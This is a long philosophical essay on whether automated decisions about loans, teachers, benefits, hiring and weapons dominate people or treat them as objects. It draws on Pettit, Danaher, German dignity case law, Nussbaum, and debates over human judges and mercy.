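For Pettit, power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to take account of the people under it. A perfectly consistent rule can be arbitrary in this sense. Software applies the same cutoff to everyone and can't sack someone out of spite, as a foreman can, but the people subject to it can still be dominated. Suppose the platform can raise the cutoff from 4.5 stars to 4.7 overnight without consulting anyone. The drivers are then at the platform's mercy, however exactly the software applies the new number. They would be much freer if they had a veto over the cutoff and could appeal to an independent tribunal, even if software still made every initial decision.

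Pettit also holds that only agents, meaning individuals or organised groups such as companies, can dominate. On his theory a mere system cannot dominate anyone, so people subject to a power need control over whoever holds it, whether or not that power works through machines.

Automation still matters because it can remove obstacles to arbitrary power. An employer who wants to sack a thousand people without good reason usually needs managers to do it, and some of them will object, delay or make exceptions. Software built to carry out the order removes that resistance. This is close to Wiener's fear that a few people would use machines to control the rest, which could come true even if the software made no errors.

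### Rule by algorithm

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher uses "algocracy" for a system of governing organised around computer algorithms. Examples might include software that chooses which tax returns to audit or which travellers to search. He argues that the legitimacy of a public decision depends on whether citizens can take part in making it and understand how officials reached it, as well as on its results.

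Danaher adapts an argument for rule by experts that the American philosopher David Estlund examined. The argument is that some public questions have better and worse answers, that a few people are more likely than the rest to find the better ones, and that those few should therefore rule. Estlund replies that knowing the right answer does not by itself give anyone authority over others, who may reasonably refuse to accept that person as an expert. The same argument can be made for algorithms if they find better answers than people do, and Danaher thinks it may be harder to resist.

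Danaher separates two worries. One is that governments collect and use data without people's knowledge or consent, which legislation could largely prevent. The other, which concerns him more, is that nobody may be able to understand how a system reaches its results. Making the system better may also make it harder to understand, so governments have the strongest reason to use algorithms when citizens can contribute least. He considers several remedies, including human review and technologies that would help people keep up, but doubts they would fully restore participation.

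People might also stop noticing the loss. In *Digital Normativity*, Fourneret and Yvert (2019) recall the sixteenth-century writer Étienne de La Boétie, who observed that people who lose their freedom know what they have lost, while later generations serve without regret. Fourneret and Yvert fear that people who grow up with algorithms will get used to them in the same way, without anyone forcing them to. This is a conjecture, and they grant that humans still decide how to build algorithms and what to use them for.

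One difficulty for Danaher is that citizens already take little part in much of government. Few people could explain how a central bank sets interest rates, and hardly anyone helps set them. But a parliamentary committee can question the bank's economists, and other economists can check their reasoning. With a large neural network, a program that learns its own settings from data, even experts may be unable to work out why it produced a particular result. Danaher's argument is therefore strong against opaque systems but much weaker against a published points formula for allocating council flats, which the council can debate line by line and a computer can apply.

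Participation in government is also collective, so a tenant may have voted for the councillors who approved the formula and still have no say when it is applied to her. The argument is of little use to someone refused a loan by a private bank, since citizens do not normally take part in a bank's decisions.

### What could a teacher reasonably endorse?

*Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI* (Bhorat, 2023) proposes a right that would protect, among other things, individual autonomy, or people's ability to make their own decisions. But many automated decisions don't directly interfere with that ability. A woman refused a loan can decide as freely as before, although she may have fewer options. Her complaint is about how the lender made its decision about her.

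In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) also treat this complaint as a matter of autonomy. People have their own sense of what matters, and they can cooperate on fair terms if others do the same. Respecting their autonomy therefore means treating them in ways they could accept, either because the treatment fits their values or because it is part of a fair arrangement.

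*What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, a chapter of *Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), argues that an action is permissible only if it would be allowed by principles that everyone subject to the action could reasonably endorse. The chapter draws on several moral theories, including Kant's and that of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who asks whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. The word "reasonably" matters because a burglar would prefer a world without burglary laws, but he can't reasonably object to them when his victims would be much worse off without them.

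Their main example is IMPACT, a scoring system that the public schools of Washington, DC, used to identify and remove ineffective teachers. The schools fired roughly the lowest-scoring 2% of teachers in 2010 and 5% in 2011. The case for the system was plausible, because it gave teachers little to gain from flattering their superiors and might have improved pupils' education.

For many teachers, a large part of the score came from a value-added model, which is meant to isolate a teacher's contribution to pupils' results in annual tests. In a simple version, the model predicts each pupil's result, mainly from earlier tests, and averages the differences between the actual and predicted results. If a class is predicted to average 60 points and averages 57, the teacher's value added is minus 3. A model can adjust for family income but not for everything that happens to a child, so the number does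 not show whether the lessons were poor or several pupils became homeless that year.

Reliability is one of the four criteria by which Rubel, Castro and Pham judge the system. The American Statistical Association reported that, in most studies, teachers account for about 1% to 14% of the variation in test scores. A good model might still detect an effect that small. The association's more damaging finding is that the estimates have such large margins of error that rankings of teachers are unstable, even with several years of data. A teacher can reasonably accept losing her job for teaching badly, but not for a chance fluctuation in her ranking.

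Another criterion is responsibility. Suppose two teachers get low scores from a system that measures pupils' learning accurately, one because she set the wrong work and the other because her classroom's air conditioning was broken. Only the first is responsible for her score. The second might have repaired the air conditioning herself, but the school could not reasonably expect that. In the richest of the city's eight wards, nearly a quarter of pupils came from low-income families, compared with 88% in the poorest, where fewer teachers received high ratings. The gap in ratings could reflect worse teaching, but poverty is an obvious alternative explanation.

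The stakes also matter, since teachers might welcome the same flawed scores as private feedback but not as grounds for dismissal. The last criterion, relative burden, concerns who bears the harms of the system. Teachers from ethnic minorities tended to work in the poorest wards, so IMPACT may have added to disadvantages they already faced.

Alyson Perschke, a fourth-grade teacher, impressed her classroom observers so much that they asked to film her as an example to others. That same year, her value-added score pulled an otherwise flawless evaluation down to average. It is unclear whether the observers or the model were wrong, but the problem is clearer in a case from Tennessee. The state did not test the subjects that Teresa Wagner and Jennifer Braeuner taught, so it included a schoolwide score in their evaluations. Wagner missed a bonus and Braeuner could not be considered for tenure, partly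 because of results in subjects they did not teach.

IMPACT does badly on this test, but mainly because it was a poor measure of teaching. A system that accurately measured only good teaching could satisfy all four criteria without a human reviewing individual cases. A headteacher who sacked people because she disliked them would fail the test. The test is therefore a strong argument against bad evaluation, but not for requiring a human evaluator.

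The three authors say that their list of criteria is incomplete, and their discussion of Eric Loomis, the Wisconsin defendant, suggests adding a chance to reply. They think the court wronged him even if the secret risk score did not affect his sentence, because he could not understand how he had been assessed and use that to argue his case. A teacher might likewise refuse to endorse even an accurate system if she had no chance to reply to it. Her objection brings back the demand that someone answer to her, though a competent appeal panel might satisfy it.

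### Whose decision was it?

The main objection to these arguments is that machines don't control anyone. A school district that uses software to fire teachers has chosen to do so and could switch the software off. On this view, complaints about rule by machines obscure an ordinary conflict between employers and workers, or lenders and borrowers. They may even help the employers and lenders by directing people's anger at the software.

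Much of the objection is right, and Wiener had already said so. But it assumes that people can see who is in control. Rubel and colleagues call it "agency laundering" when someone distances themselves from a morally suspect action by attributing the decision to an algorithm. As they explained more fully in 2019, someone responsible for an outcome gives a process a part in producing it and presents the process as neutral or reliable. This hides the person's own part, so others do not demand an account of it.

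The IMPACT teacher evaluation system gave officials many opportunities to present human choices as a model's results. A value-added model can rank teachers, but it cannot determine how low a score justifies dismissal, or how much weight test results should have relative to classroom observations. People made those choices, and an official who tells a teacher that the data have shown her to be ineffective leaves them out.

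According to *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, Houston's school district dismissed teachers solely on the basis of scores from a similar system and refused to correct clerical errors in the scores. The district argued that a correction would mean rerunning the analysis for all its teachers, which would be expensive and would change every other teacher's report. The difficulty was real, but the district had chosen to rely on a system in which it could not cheaply correct a mistake about one person, and it could have stopped using the scores for dismissals.

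The reply based on agency laundering is that owners do control their machines, but the machines still matter because they can make it harder to hold the owners to account. French legislators feared something similar when they warned in 1977 of a flight from responsibility, and OQ faced this problem when SCHUFA said that lenders made the decisions.

But people can launder responsibility without software. A manager can blame a consultant's report or a policy from head office. Wiener described bureaus, armies and corporations as machines "of flesh and blood", and thought them just as dangerous. A score may hide responsibility better than a report, because it looks objective and few people can check it. Even so, a company that publishes its cutoff, defends it in its own name and compensates people for its mistakes is not laundering responsibility, even if no human reviews each case.

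A second reply is that people who formally keep control may find it too risky to use. Fourneret and Yvert give the example of Belgian judges who receive an algorithm's estimate of whether a prisoner will reoffend. If a judge releases a prisoner against the algorithm's advice and he commits another crime, critics will say she ignored an objective prediction. If she follows the advice and it proves wrong, she can blame the algorithm. She may therefore never go against it in practice, and then she is no longer really deciding, even though the algorithm has no will of its own. Fourneret and Yvert offer no data on how often this happens, and it would take experiments to find out how far human reviewers defer to algorithms.

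### People above machines

A more direct argument for human control is that people rank above machines. Celeste and De Gregorio, in *Digital Humanism*, find this principle in Article 12 of the constitution of Bremen, a German city-state, which places the human being above technology and machines. They argue that the GDPR's rule on automated decisions rests on the same idea, and that human dignity should come before economic efficiency. They write that even if a machine one day understood 99.9% of human nature, the law should protect the rest by not letting a machine alone decide important parts of someone's life.

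But a bank clerk does not understand 99.9% of an applicant either. Ranking people above machines also leaves many disputes over automated decisions unresolved, because they are usually between people. When software refuses a loan, the applicant's interests conflict with those of the bank's owners and perhaps those of other borrowers, who pay less if the bank makes fewer bad loans. Efficiency can also serve dignity, for instance when software pays a benefit today that an overworked office would have paid much later. Celeste and De Gregorio try to reconcile the GDPR's exceptions with dignity by describing the right to human intervention as a right to ask for a "re-humanisation" of the decision.

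AI developers have also begun to write human control into their rules for models, mostly for reasons of safety. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) tells its AI model Claude generally to put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current phase of AI development. The stated reason is that current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. This makes oversight a precaution, and the case for it, unlike a claim based on dignity, would weaken if developers could show that a model's values were sound. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. The rules described by THE Journal in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026) are safety rules, although the code's title suggests a concern for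 human worth. Models must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than work around their restrictions. Rules like these keep a model under the control of the people who build and use it, but a bank's model could follow them all and still refuse someone a loan without any human considering the application.

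## Can an automated decision treat a person as an object?

When software rejects a woman's loan application, she may complain that the bank treated her as an object. The bank did not literally do so, since it wrote to her by name, asked her to read its terms and would have held her to a contract. Her complaint must be that the bank ignored something about her that objects lack. German constitutional lawyers have argued since the 1950s about what that something is.

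### The object formula

The Basic Law, Germany's constitution of 1949, begins by declaring human dignity inviolable but does not define it. Theodor Heuss, who helped draft the text and became the first federal president, called the phrase an "uninterpreted thesis". In the 1950s the law professor Günter Dürig proposed a test for violations of dignity, known as the object formula. It holds that degrading a person to an object, a mere means or a replaceable quantity violates that person's dignity. *Ist unsere Betriebs- und Arbeitsordnung verfassungswidrig?* (Vilmar, 1969) quotes a passage in which Dürig blamed the technical vocabulary of his time for making people sound like things that one can "register" or "replace". Lawyers usually trace Dürig's test to Kant's formula of humanity, although *On the Dignity of Man in Kant* (von der Pfordten, 2009) points out that Kant's *Groundwork* does not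 attach dignity to that formula.

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969) concerned a Bavarian woman who was fined 100 marks for refusing to answer a compulsory household survey. The judges held that the state would treat people as things if it forced them to have their entire personality registered and catalogued, even anonymously, but that asking where she had spent her holidays did not go that far. The Federal Constitutional Court (1983) found that the data collection planned for a national census did not do so either, so keeping a file on someone is not enough to make her an object.

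Forcing a person to act against her interests does not by itself treat her as an object, since the law does that to every taxpayer. In a 1970 judgment on wiretapping, the court conceded that people are often mere objects of the law in this sense, and that this alone does not violate their dignity. The legal philosopher Horst Dreier quotes the concession in the *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* (2001). He also calls Dürig's wording a tautology, because it amounts to saying that degrading people violates their dignity. The court has since narrowed the test to whether the treatment calls into question someone's standing as a subject, meaning a conscious being with rights.

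The best-known ruling on treating people as objects concerns hijacked aircraft. After the September 2001 attacks, Germany passed a law that let its armed forces shoot down an airliner if hijackers meant to use it as a weapon. The Federal Constitutional Court struck the law down in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) because the state would be killing trapped passengers and crew as a means of saving people on the ground. The court held that this was wrong even if they would probably die anyway, and it dismissed as a fiction the idea that people consent to this by boarding a plane. But it found no violation of dignity in shooting down a plane that carries only the attackers, because this holds them responsible for what they have chosen to do, and they can prevent it at any time by turning away.

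Whether the state treats someone as an object seems to depend on whether it is responding to her own conduct and whether she can still change the outcome. It can't depend on the gravity of the harm, because passengers and attackers would suffer the same harm. By the same reasoning, a bank that refuses an applicant because she stopped repaying her last loan treats her as a subject, and software could apply that rule. Refusing her because her neighbours tend to default is harder to defend.

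The formula is awkward for everyday decisions because German law treats dignity as absolute. Courts may weigh most rights against other interests, but not dignity. If every automated refusal violated dignity, a bank could not defend itself by pointing to cheaper loans for everyone else. Dreier fears that if courts find violations everywhere, they will start weighing dignity after all and so destroy its absolute protection. One of his examples is a man who went through three courts because automated official letters printed the "ö" in his name as "oe". Courts could preserve the absolute protection by keeping the formula for atrocities, but then it would not help a loan applicant.

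Some lawyers nevertheless apply the formula to software. *Algorithmic Discrimination From the Perspective of Human Dignity* (Orwat, 2024) cites a commentary by Ulrich Dammann and Spiros Simitis on the EU's 1995 directive. They read its rule on automated decisions as a protection against becoming a mere object of computer operations, because an assessment based only on stored data ignores the person's individuality. Mario Martini and David Nink reply that analysing data about a person does not make her an object. In their view, an automated decision by a public authority threatens her standing as a subject only if it harms her and leaves her no suitable way to defend herself. This fits the court's reasoning about the hijackers, who could turn away, and means that an effective appeal would satisfy the formula.

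The formula began as a limit on the state, but private companies such as banks cannot simply ignore it. Dürig wrote in his commentary that the state must also protect people's dignity against attacks by private parties. As Orwat notes, the court ruled in 2019 that fundamental rights can bind a dominant company almost as strictly as they bind the state.

### Seven ways to treat a person as a thing

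Dürig combined several complaints in one sentence. In *Objectification*, the American philosopher Martha Nussbaum (1995) separates seven ways of treating a person as an object and argues that none implies any other. Some can be harmless or even good, depending on the context. She was writing mainly about sex, but her list can also be applied to a loan refusal. *Understanding Objectification* (Papadaki, 2012) gives the full list.

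| Feature | Treating the person as | Does it fit an automated loan refusal? |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumentality | a tool for one's own purposes | Poorly |
| Denial of autonomy | unable to govern her own life | Not by itself |
| Inertness | unable to act | Only if nothing she does could change the result |
| Fungibility | interchangeable with others | Yes |
| Violability | having no boundaries that others must respect | Poorly |
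| Ownership | something one can buy or sell | Poorly |
| Denial of subjectivity | something whose experiences and feelings do not count | Often |

Instrumentality, or treating someone as a tool, is closest to Kant's "merely as a means", but it fits a loan refusal badly because the bank has decided not to use the applicant. The bank does use the customers it accepts, since it earns interest from them. Violability and ownership might describe how a data broker collects and sells her records, but that would be just as objectionable if a human then decided on the loan. Whether the bank treats her as inert, or unable to act, depends on the software's design. It treats her as able to act if she can qualify by paying off a credit card, but not if the software relies on the street where she grew up, which she can't change.

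Fungibility fits much better. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Objectification* defines it as treating a person as interchangeable with other objects. Most scoring software gives the same result for the same entries, so the bank could replace the applicant with anyone who has an identical record without changing the result. But people often want candidates to be treated as interchangeable, as when exam scripts are marked anonymously to prevent favouritism.

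Respect for persons can be impersonal in the same way. *Respect as a Lens for the Design of AI Systems* (Seymour, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2022) quotes the complaint that respect as Kant understood it "flenses the individual down to the bare bones of abstract personhood". Everyone receives this respect for being a person, so it doesn't depend on anything that distinguishes one person from another. The paper contrasts it with the philosopher Robin Dillon's idea of care respect, which means responding to the needs of a particular individual. Few people want care respect from a bank, but a claimant explaining her illness to a benefits office might well want it.

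Denial of subjectivity is the other feature that seems to fit, because no one considers what a refusal will be like for the applicant, who may need the money for a funeral. But a decision can take her experience into account without anyone thinking about it. A bank could program its software to prioritize emergencies, while a tired loan officer might reject the same application without considering the funeral. The feature fits whenever the bank's criteria leave out hardship, whether software or a loan officer applies them.

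### One hundred applicants, one score

Suppose that 100 applicants share the same recorded features and that 20 of them will default. A well-made score gives each of them a 0.20 probability of default. The bank lends only to people who score below 0.15, so it refuses all 100, including the 80 who would have repaid. None of the 80 can point to a mistake in the score, because 20% of the group will in fact default.

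The cutoff may be reasonable too. Suppose the bank earns 150 euros on a loan that the customer repays and loses 850 euros on one that she doesn't. If the probability of default is *p*, the average profit per loan is 150(1 − *p*) − 850*p*, or 150 − 1,000*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.15. If the bank lent to all 100 applicants, it would earn 12,000 euros from the 80 who repay and lose 17,000 on the 20 who default, a net loss of 5,000 euros.

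More data would help some of the 80. Rent payments, for example, might divide the applicants into 50 people who score 0.10, of whom 5 will default, and 50 who score 0.30, of whom 15 will. The bank lends to everyone who scores 0.10, at an overall profit of 2,500 euros, and refuses the rest. It now turns away 35 people who would have repaid, instead of 80, but those 35 have the same complaint as before. Orwat argues that "prediction" is a misleading word for this kind of scoring, because the software assigns a person to a category without examining her individually. Developers have often built that category from other people's records.

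A loan officer with the same 100 files could not tell the 80 from the 20 either. If she relied on her experience, she would be doing statistics from memory, probably with a smaller sample. If she approved a few applicants on a hunch, she would be choosing at random or by prejudice. She could do better by phoning the applicants and learning something that was not in the files, but the improvement would come from the new evidence. Software that can read free text could also ask questions and use the answers.

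The legal scholar Benjamin Eidelson's account of treating people as individuals does not rule out statistics. As Orwat summarises it, whoever judges a person must give appropriate weight to relevant and reasonably available evidence of how she has exercised her autonomy in shaping her life. Judgements about her choices must also not disparage her ability to make them as an autonomous agent.

One of the 100 might have missed her payments while her husband controlled their joint account, and have paid every bill on time since she left him. If her bank statements show this and the bank ignores them, it fails to treat her as an individual, whether it uses a loan officer or software. If the bank had no practical way to find out, it has turned down a good borrower but has not failed her in this respect. As for disparagement, a score of 0.20 leaves open whether she will choose to repay, as four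 out of five people with her record do. A bank that recorded her as "a defaulter" would be treating her choice as already made.

Software can therefore meet Eidelson's conditions, and a loan officer can fail them. Much depends on what information counts as reasonably available, since interviewing every applicant costs money that borrowers ultimately pay. Orwat thinks human decision-makers may be necessary to gather enough information and judge each situation. But he also warns that a bank must collect more data about applicants to treat them as individuals, and may end up cataloguing their whole personality, which the court forbade the state to do in 1969. He proposes leaving people in control of the data about themselves. The woman could then show the bank her recent statements and keep her medical history private.

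### Leaving out the human

Fritts and Cabrera, in *AI Recruitment Algorithms and the Dehumanization Problem*, think that hiring software can damage the relationship between employer and employee even if it judges well. They took up the subject because human resources staff had named dehumanisation as their main ethical worry about such software. The staff are worried about the removal of humans from the hiring process. The word usually means regarding people as less than human, as the Nazis regarded Jews, and Fritts and Cabrera think it would be offensive to compare a hiring program with that. Removing humans from a task isn't wrong in itself, since nobody minds a robot vacuuming the floor, so Fritts and Cabrera need to explain why it might be wrong in hiring.

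Fritts and Cabrera borrow an idea from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who argues that Twitter replaces the many things people want from a conversation with likes, retweets and followers. He calls such values artificial because someone else has supplied them and they are much clearer than the values people live by, which conflict and are hard to compare exactly. Fritts and Cabrera argue that hiring software also uses artificial values, because programmers supply them and give them precise weights.

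Their example is a dancer who has trained since childhood to audition for the New York City Ballet. The judges go home before her turn and leave a program to assess the remaining dancers by analysing film of their dancing and millions of other data points. She may think her chances have fallen, because she knows how to move people but not how to get a program to choose her. Even if she gets the place, the victory may feel hollow, because she won it through a comparison of thousands of details about the dancers and her dancing did not move anyone.

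The example is persuasive partly because it is about ballet. A ballet company needs dancers who can move an audience, so the judges' emotions are evidence of how well she will do the job, whereas a forklift driver's job doesn't require this ability. Fritts and Cabrera say that a dancer's job differs from an ordinary one only in degree, but the difference may be large. A driver hired by software can still form a good relationship with a supervisor on the first day.

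Bureaucracies also process people as cases. A personnel officer may have to award each applicant up to five points for qualifications and three for experience, then offer the job to whoever has the most. Someone else chose those weights, and they are explicit, so the officer works with artificial values in exactly the sense that Fritts and Cabrera describe. Some software, such as a large neural network, fits their description less well because it may weigh an applicant's qualities in ways that nobody can state.

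The German sociologist Max Weber regarded this impersonality as bureaucracy's great strength. In *Economy and Society* (1922), he wrote that bureaucracy develops more perfectly the more it is "dehumanized", meaning that officials keep love, hatred and other personal feelings out of their work. This benefits applicants without connections. Fritts and Cabrera concede much of the point. They imagine the dancer giving an identical performance to judges who recently had a bad experience with someone who looked like her, and who reject her without knowing why. Judges who can be moved by an applicant can also be prejudiced against her, and Fritts and Cabrera would settle this trade-off job by job, perhaps by using software only to screen applications.

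Vilmar used the comparison to criticize bureaucracy. He drew on Dürig's formula to argue that people's dignity suffers wherever they merely take orders, and that much of West German industry might therefore be unconstitutional. On his view, much ordinary work violates dignity, as automated refusals do.

Unlike most software, a clerk can bend a rule that produces an absurd result, or ask her manager about it. Orwat points out that fully automated rules normally make this technically impossible, although general rules need some discretion to fit situations that no one foresaw. But a person's discretion also depends on how the organisation works. A call-centre worker whose screen offers only a "decline" button has none, while a system that sends unusual cases to someone with the authority to make exceptions leaves more room for it, even if software decides all the rest.

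### Can software humiliate anyone?

Most of Orwat's argument concerns discrimination, which he thinks can violate dignity by treating some people as worth less than others. The danger is greatest when software disadvantages people because of their ethnicity, sex or disability and denies them something they depend on, such as welfare. Discrimination can also be hard to escape. If software marks a district as dangerous, police may patrol it more and record more crime there, which makes its residents look even riskier.

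A sceptic may reply that only someone who looks down on people can degrade them. Rain that ruins a wedding doesn't humiliate the couple. Software has no opinion about anyone's worth, so it seems unable to express a low opinion of anyone.

The Israeli philosopher Avishai Margalit gives the best-known account of humiliation in *The Decent Society* (1996). He defines it as behaviour or conditions that give people a sound reason to think their self-respect has been injured, whether or not they feel humiliated. Feeling humiliated is not enough without such a reason. Margalit holds that only human beings can humiliate, though they need not intend to, and that living conditions can be humiliating if other people brought them about. Software can therefore create humiliating conditions, unlike rain, because people build it and decide to use it on others. The humiliator is whoever deploys the software,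 even if they feel no contempt for the people whose cases it handles.

The legal philosopher Deborah Hellman takes a similar view of discrimination, and Reinhardt applies it to algorithms in *When is algorithmic discrimination wrong?* Hellman holds that discrimination is wrong when it demeans people, and that whether it does so depends on the social context. Nelson Mandela recalled that South African prisons gave long trousers to white and Asian prisoners but only shorts to black ones. Shorts suited the climate, but they marked grown men as boys, and would have done so even if the prisoners had liked them and the guards had meant no insult. Reinhardt thinks this approach suits algorithms especially well, because people often don't know how software has classified them, and it may disadvantage some groups without anyone having planned it.

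Margalit's account defeats the objection that humiliation requires contempt, but it does not show that automated refusals generally humiliate, because the person refused still needs a sound reason to feel humiliated. An honest driver whose account Uber's software blocked for fraud has one, since the company treated him as a cheat. A man refused a second credit card because of a score of 0.20 probably doesn't, because the score estimates the bank's risk of losing money and implies nothing about his worth. Someone whose benefit claim is flagged may have one where officials have long treated claimants as cheats, because people will understand the flag as another accusation.

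### Killing by machine

The claim that software can treat people as objects is most convincing for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention once someone has activated them. Such a weapon might attack anyone in a certain area who is carrying a rifle. Its targets would be interchangeable, it would destroy their bodies, and their fear would have no effect on it. If it could not recognise surrender, nothing they did after it detected them would help. These are four of Nussbaum's features, and they are much more serious here than in a loan refusal.

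Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and then the United Nations expert on unlawful killings, called for a moratorium on autonomous weapons in a 2013 report. He wrote that machines "lack morality and mortality" and so should not have power over human life and death. He argued that if it is inherently wrong to let them decide whom to kill, no degree of technical skill can justify using them. In later work he said that these weapons reduce people to targets, with no one to consider whether there is an alternative to killing them.

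The American philosopher Peter Asaro reaches a similar conclusion in *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2012). He argues that killing is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, which requires a human being who weighs the reasons for it and can be held responsible. His argument rests partly on due process, the right to fair procedures before the state takes away something important. He thinks due process includes being able to question whether a rule should apply in the circumstances, and to appeal to human understanding. The targets of an autonomous weapon could do neither, even if it always identified them correctly.

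The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that autonomous weapons threaten the victim's dignity more than other weapons do. In *Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?* (2016), he argues that it makes no difference to the victims' dignity whether a human or a machine selected them. The comparison with existing weapons supports him. A pilot who bombs a barracks knows nothing about the soldiers asleep inside, and an artillery shell can kill someone who is trying to surrender.

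Heyns and Asaro could answer that a gunner at least decides to fire at a particular place and moment. Someone who releases an autonomous weapon for a week decides about whoever turns up, much as Uber's staff wrote rules in advance for drivers in general. But this is a difference of degree, and a landmine may wait years for a victim. Most states have renounced anti-personnel mines, though mainly because they harm civilians.

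In *Autonomous Weapons Systems, Killer Robots and Human Dignity* (2019), the British computer scientist Amanda Sharkey accepts that these weapons can offend against dignity in several ways. But she points out that other weapons and technologies do so too, and that "dignity" has several meanings. She therefore advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone, but also to cite the laws of war, the need for human control and the danger that such weapons will make wars more likely. Those arguments depend partly on how the weapons perform, whereas the argument from dignity is supposed to hold even if they perform perfectly. A ban based on dignity could therefore lead to more civilian deaths, for example if soldiers killed ten civilians in an operation where autonomous weapons would have killed five.

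Someone who accepts the ban can still think software may sometimes refuse a loan. Martini and Nink's test was whether people can defend themselves against the decision, which the dead cannot do. A loan applicant can complain, correct her record or try another bank, if that bank doesn't rely on the same score. Someone whose benefits stop is in a worse position, because a successful appeal can restore the money but can't undo the weeks without enough food.

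## Is anyone owed a decision by a human being?

Suppose a benefits office uses software that makes fewer mistakes than its staff, takes account of any evidence a claimant sends in and reverses its decision when she proves it wrong. It is hard to argue that such software treats her as an object, but several philosophers and lawyers think she still has a moral right to have a human being decide her claim.

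Like the laws that Shany surveyed, a right to a human decision could mean an opt-out, an appeal or a ban, as the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas points out in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). A ban would apply even to claimants who would prefer to have software decide.

As long as humans decide better than machines, nobody needs a right to a human decision, because anyone who wants correct decisions will have humans make them anyway. The arguments for such a right matter only if they still hold once machines decide better.

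### Judges who could be judged

A common reason for keeping people involved in decisions is that they catch disastrous errors that machines miss. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), Brennan-Marquez and Henderson expect this reason to weaken as technology improves, so they look for a better one in democratic equality. They argue that citizens are equals only if those who judge others are open to the same kind of judgment themselves, a condition they call role-reversibility. A juror who convicts a neighbour of theft is bound by the same law and could one day be tried by a jury that includes the neighbour. A machine can't be tried for theft, so it fails this condition however good its verdicts are.

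Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think that judging is different when the people who judge could themselves be put on trial. A juror can think "there but for the grace of God go I", and the verdict becomes something that citizens impose on themselves. The two authors concede that juries did not arise for this reason, but they count it among the best reasons for keeping them. Their view also implies that robots could serve as jurors if courts ever tried robots.

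Taken strictly, the condition that judges must be exposed to the kind of decision they make would disqualify many human judges. An immigration judge will never seek asylum in her own country, and a magistrate who sentences a fifteen-year-old will never be fifteen again. A looser version might require only that judges live under the same legal system as the people they judge, but it could also allow software to decide. If a bank's directors had to apply for loans through the same scoring software as everyone else, they would be more exposed to lending decisions than a rich loan officer who never needs a loan. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can resist this only by insisting that whoever decides the particular case must be exposed, because the thought "there but for the grace of God go I" has to occur to someone while they are judging.

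Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that role-reversibility is a formal ideal that serves substantive ends, and that AI judges might achieve those ends without it. One such end could be restraint. People who never face their own laws may make cruel ones or excuse their friends, and a judge who could become a defendant has a motive to do neither. Software has no friends, so it would not need that motive to avoid favoring them. Similarly, a king's food taster had to eat the food himself because the risk to his life kept him honest, but a laboratory test for poison can be just as reliable without that risk. Ebrahimi Afrouzi concludes only that role-reversibility is necessary while humans judge and may not be once machines replace them. This is not a case for replacing human judges, and Ebrahimi Afrouzi later published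 a new argument against AI judges in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* (2024).

Equality may even be a reason to prefer automated decisions. *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram 2022) starts from theories on which people are free and equal when no one dominates or ranks above anyone else, a view close to Pettit's idea of non-domination. An official with discretion over building permits ranks above the people who need them, and having software apply the rules instead would leave those people with one fewer superior.

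Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that self-rule requires citizens to do the ruling, not just to have no superiors. The dispute is then about whether the judge's exposure is a way of protecting the people judged or part of how citizens govern themselves. A better-behaved machine removes the need for that exposure if it is a protection, but no improvement in machines makes a difference if it is part of self-government.

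### Mercy

In their later paper *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, that a humane legal system depends on mercy, and that mercy is "impossible, even in principle, to automate". They place the argument in a tradition that runs from Anaximander through Aristotle to Seneca. Seneca is an awkward source for it, though, because he addressed his essay on mercy to the emperor Nero, whom no court could try. Mercy evidently doesn't require reversible roles, even if they help.

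In a February 2026 lecture, Brennan-Marquez gave a reason why mercy is hard to automate. According to UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he contrasted justice, which concerns what people deserve, with mercy, which is by definition undeserved and which legal rules cannot fully explain. If a court programmed its software to take a year off the sentence of every first offender who looks after a sick parent, every such offender could claim the year and would not need mercy to get it. If the software instead spared people at random, that would be a lottery rather than mercy. The summary of the lecture makes a weaker claim than the 2023 article, describing mercy only as "far harder to automate".

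But people can also show mercy through a general rule. In January 1977 President Jimmy Carter pardoned the men who had evaded the draft during the Vietnam War. They had no claim to a pardon until he granted it, and it would have been just as merciful if a computer had sorted the files and printed the letters, because Carter was the one who chose to show mercy. However, a pardon for a whole class of people does little for someone whose situation nobody foresaw.

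Tasioulas has a different idea of mercy. He thinks there are good reasons, such as repentance or an abusive upbringing, to treat people more leniently than they deserve, and he rejects the view that mercy is in some special way impossible to codify. On his account, software could pass the same sentences as a merciful judge, but they would not mean the same thing, because software does not share the human condition and cannot express fellow feeling. The defendant would still get the leniency, which most defendants would probably care about more than its meaning.

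Pope Leo XIV applies the worry to everyday decisions in *Magnifica Humanitas* (May 2026), an encyclical, or letter of papal teaching. In paragraph 102 he warns against leaving decisions about jobs, credit, public services and even reputations entirely to systems that lack compassion, mercy, forgiveness and "the hope that people are able to change". That hope is a fair challenge to scoring, which infers what people will do from what they and others have done. A man who defaulted at 22 may be a different borrower at 30. Software can allow for this by giving recent payments more weight, and lawmakers can require a kind of forgiveness by making credit agencies delete old defaults.

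Leo might welcome such a rule, since he wants forgiveness to be a real political action and remarks that empathy can be simulated. He also objects to an algorithm selecting who is worthy when no one is responsible for the judgment, and to excluding people without a chance to appeal. A deployer could meet much of this criticism by taking responsibility for its software and running a proper appeals process, even if a human did not make each decision.

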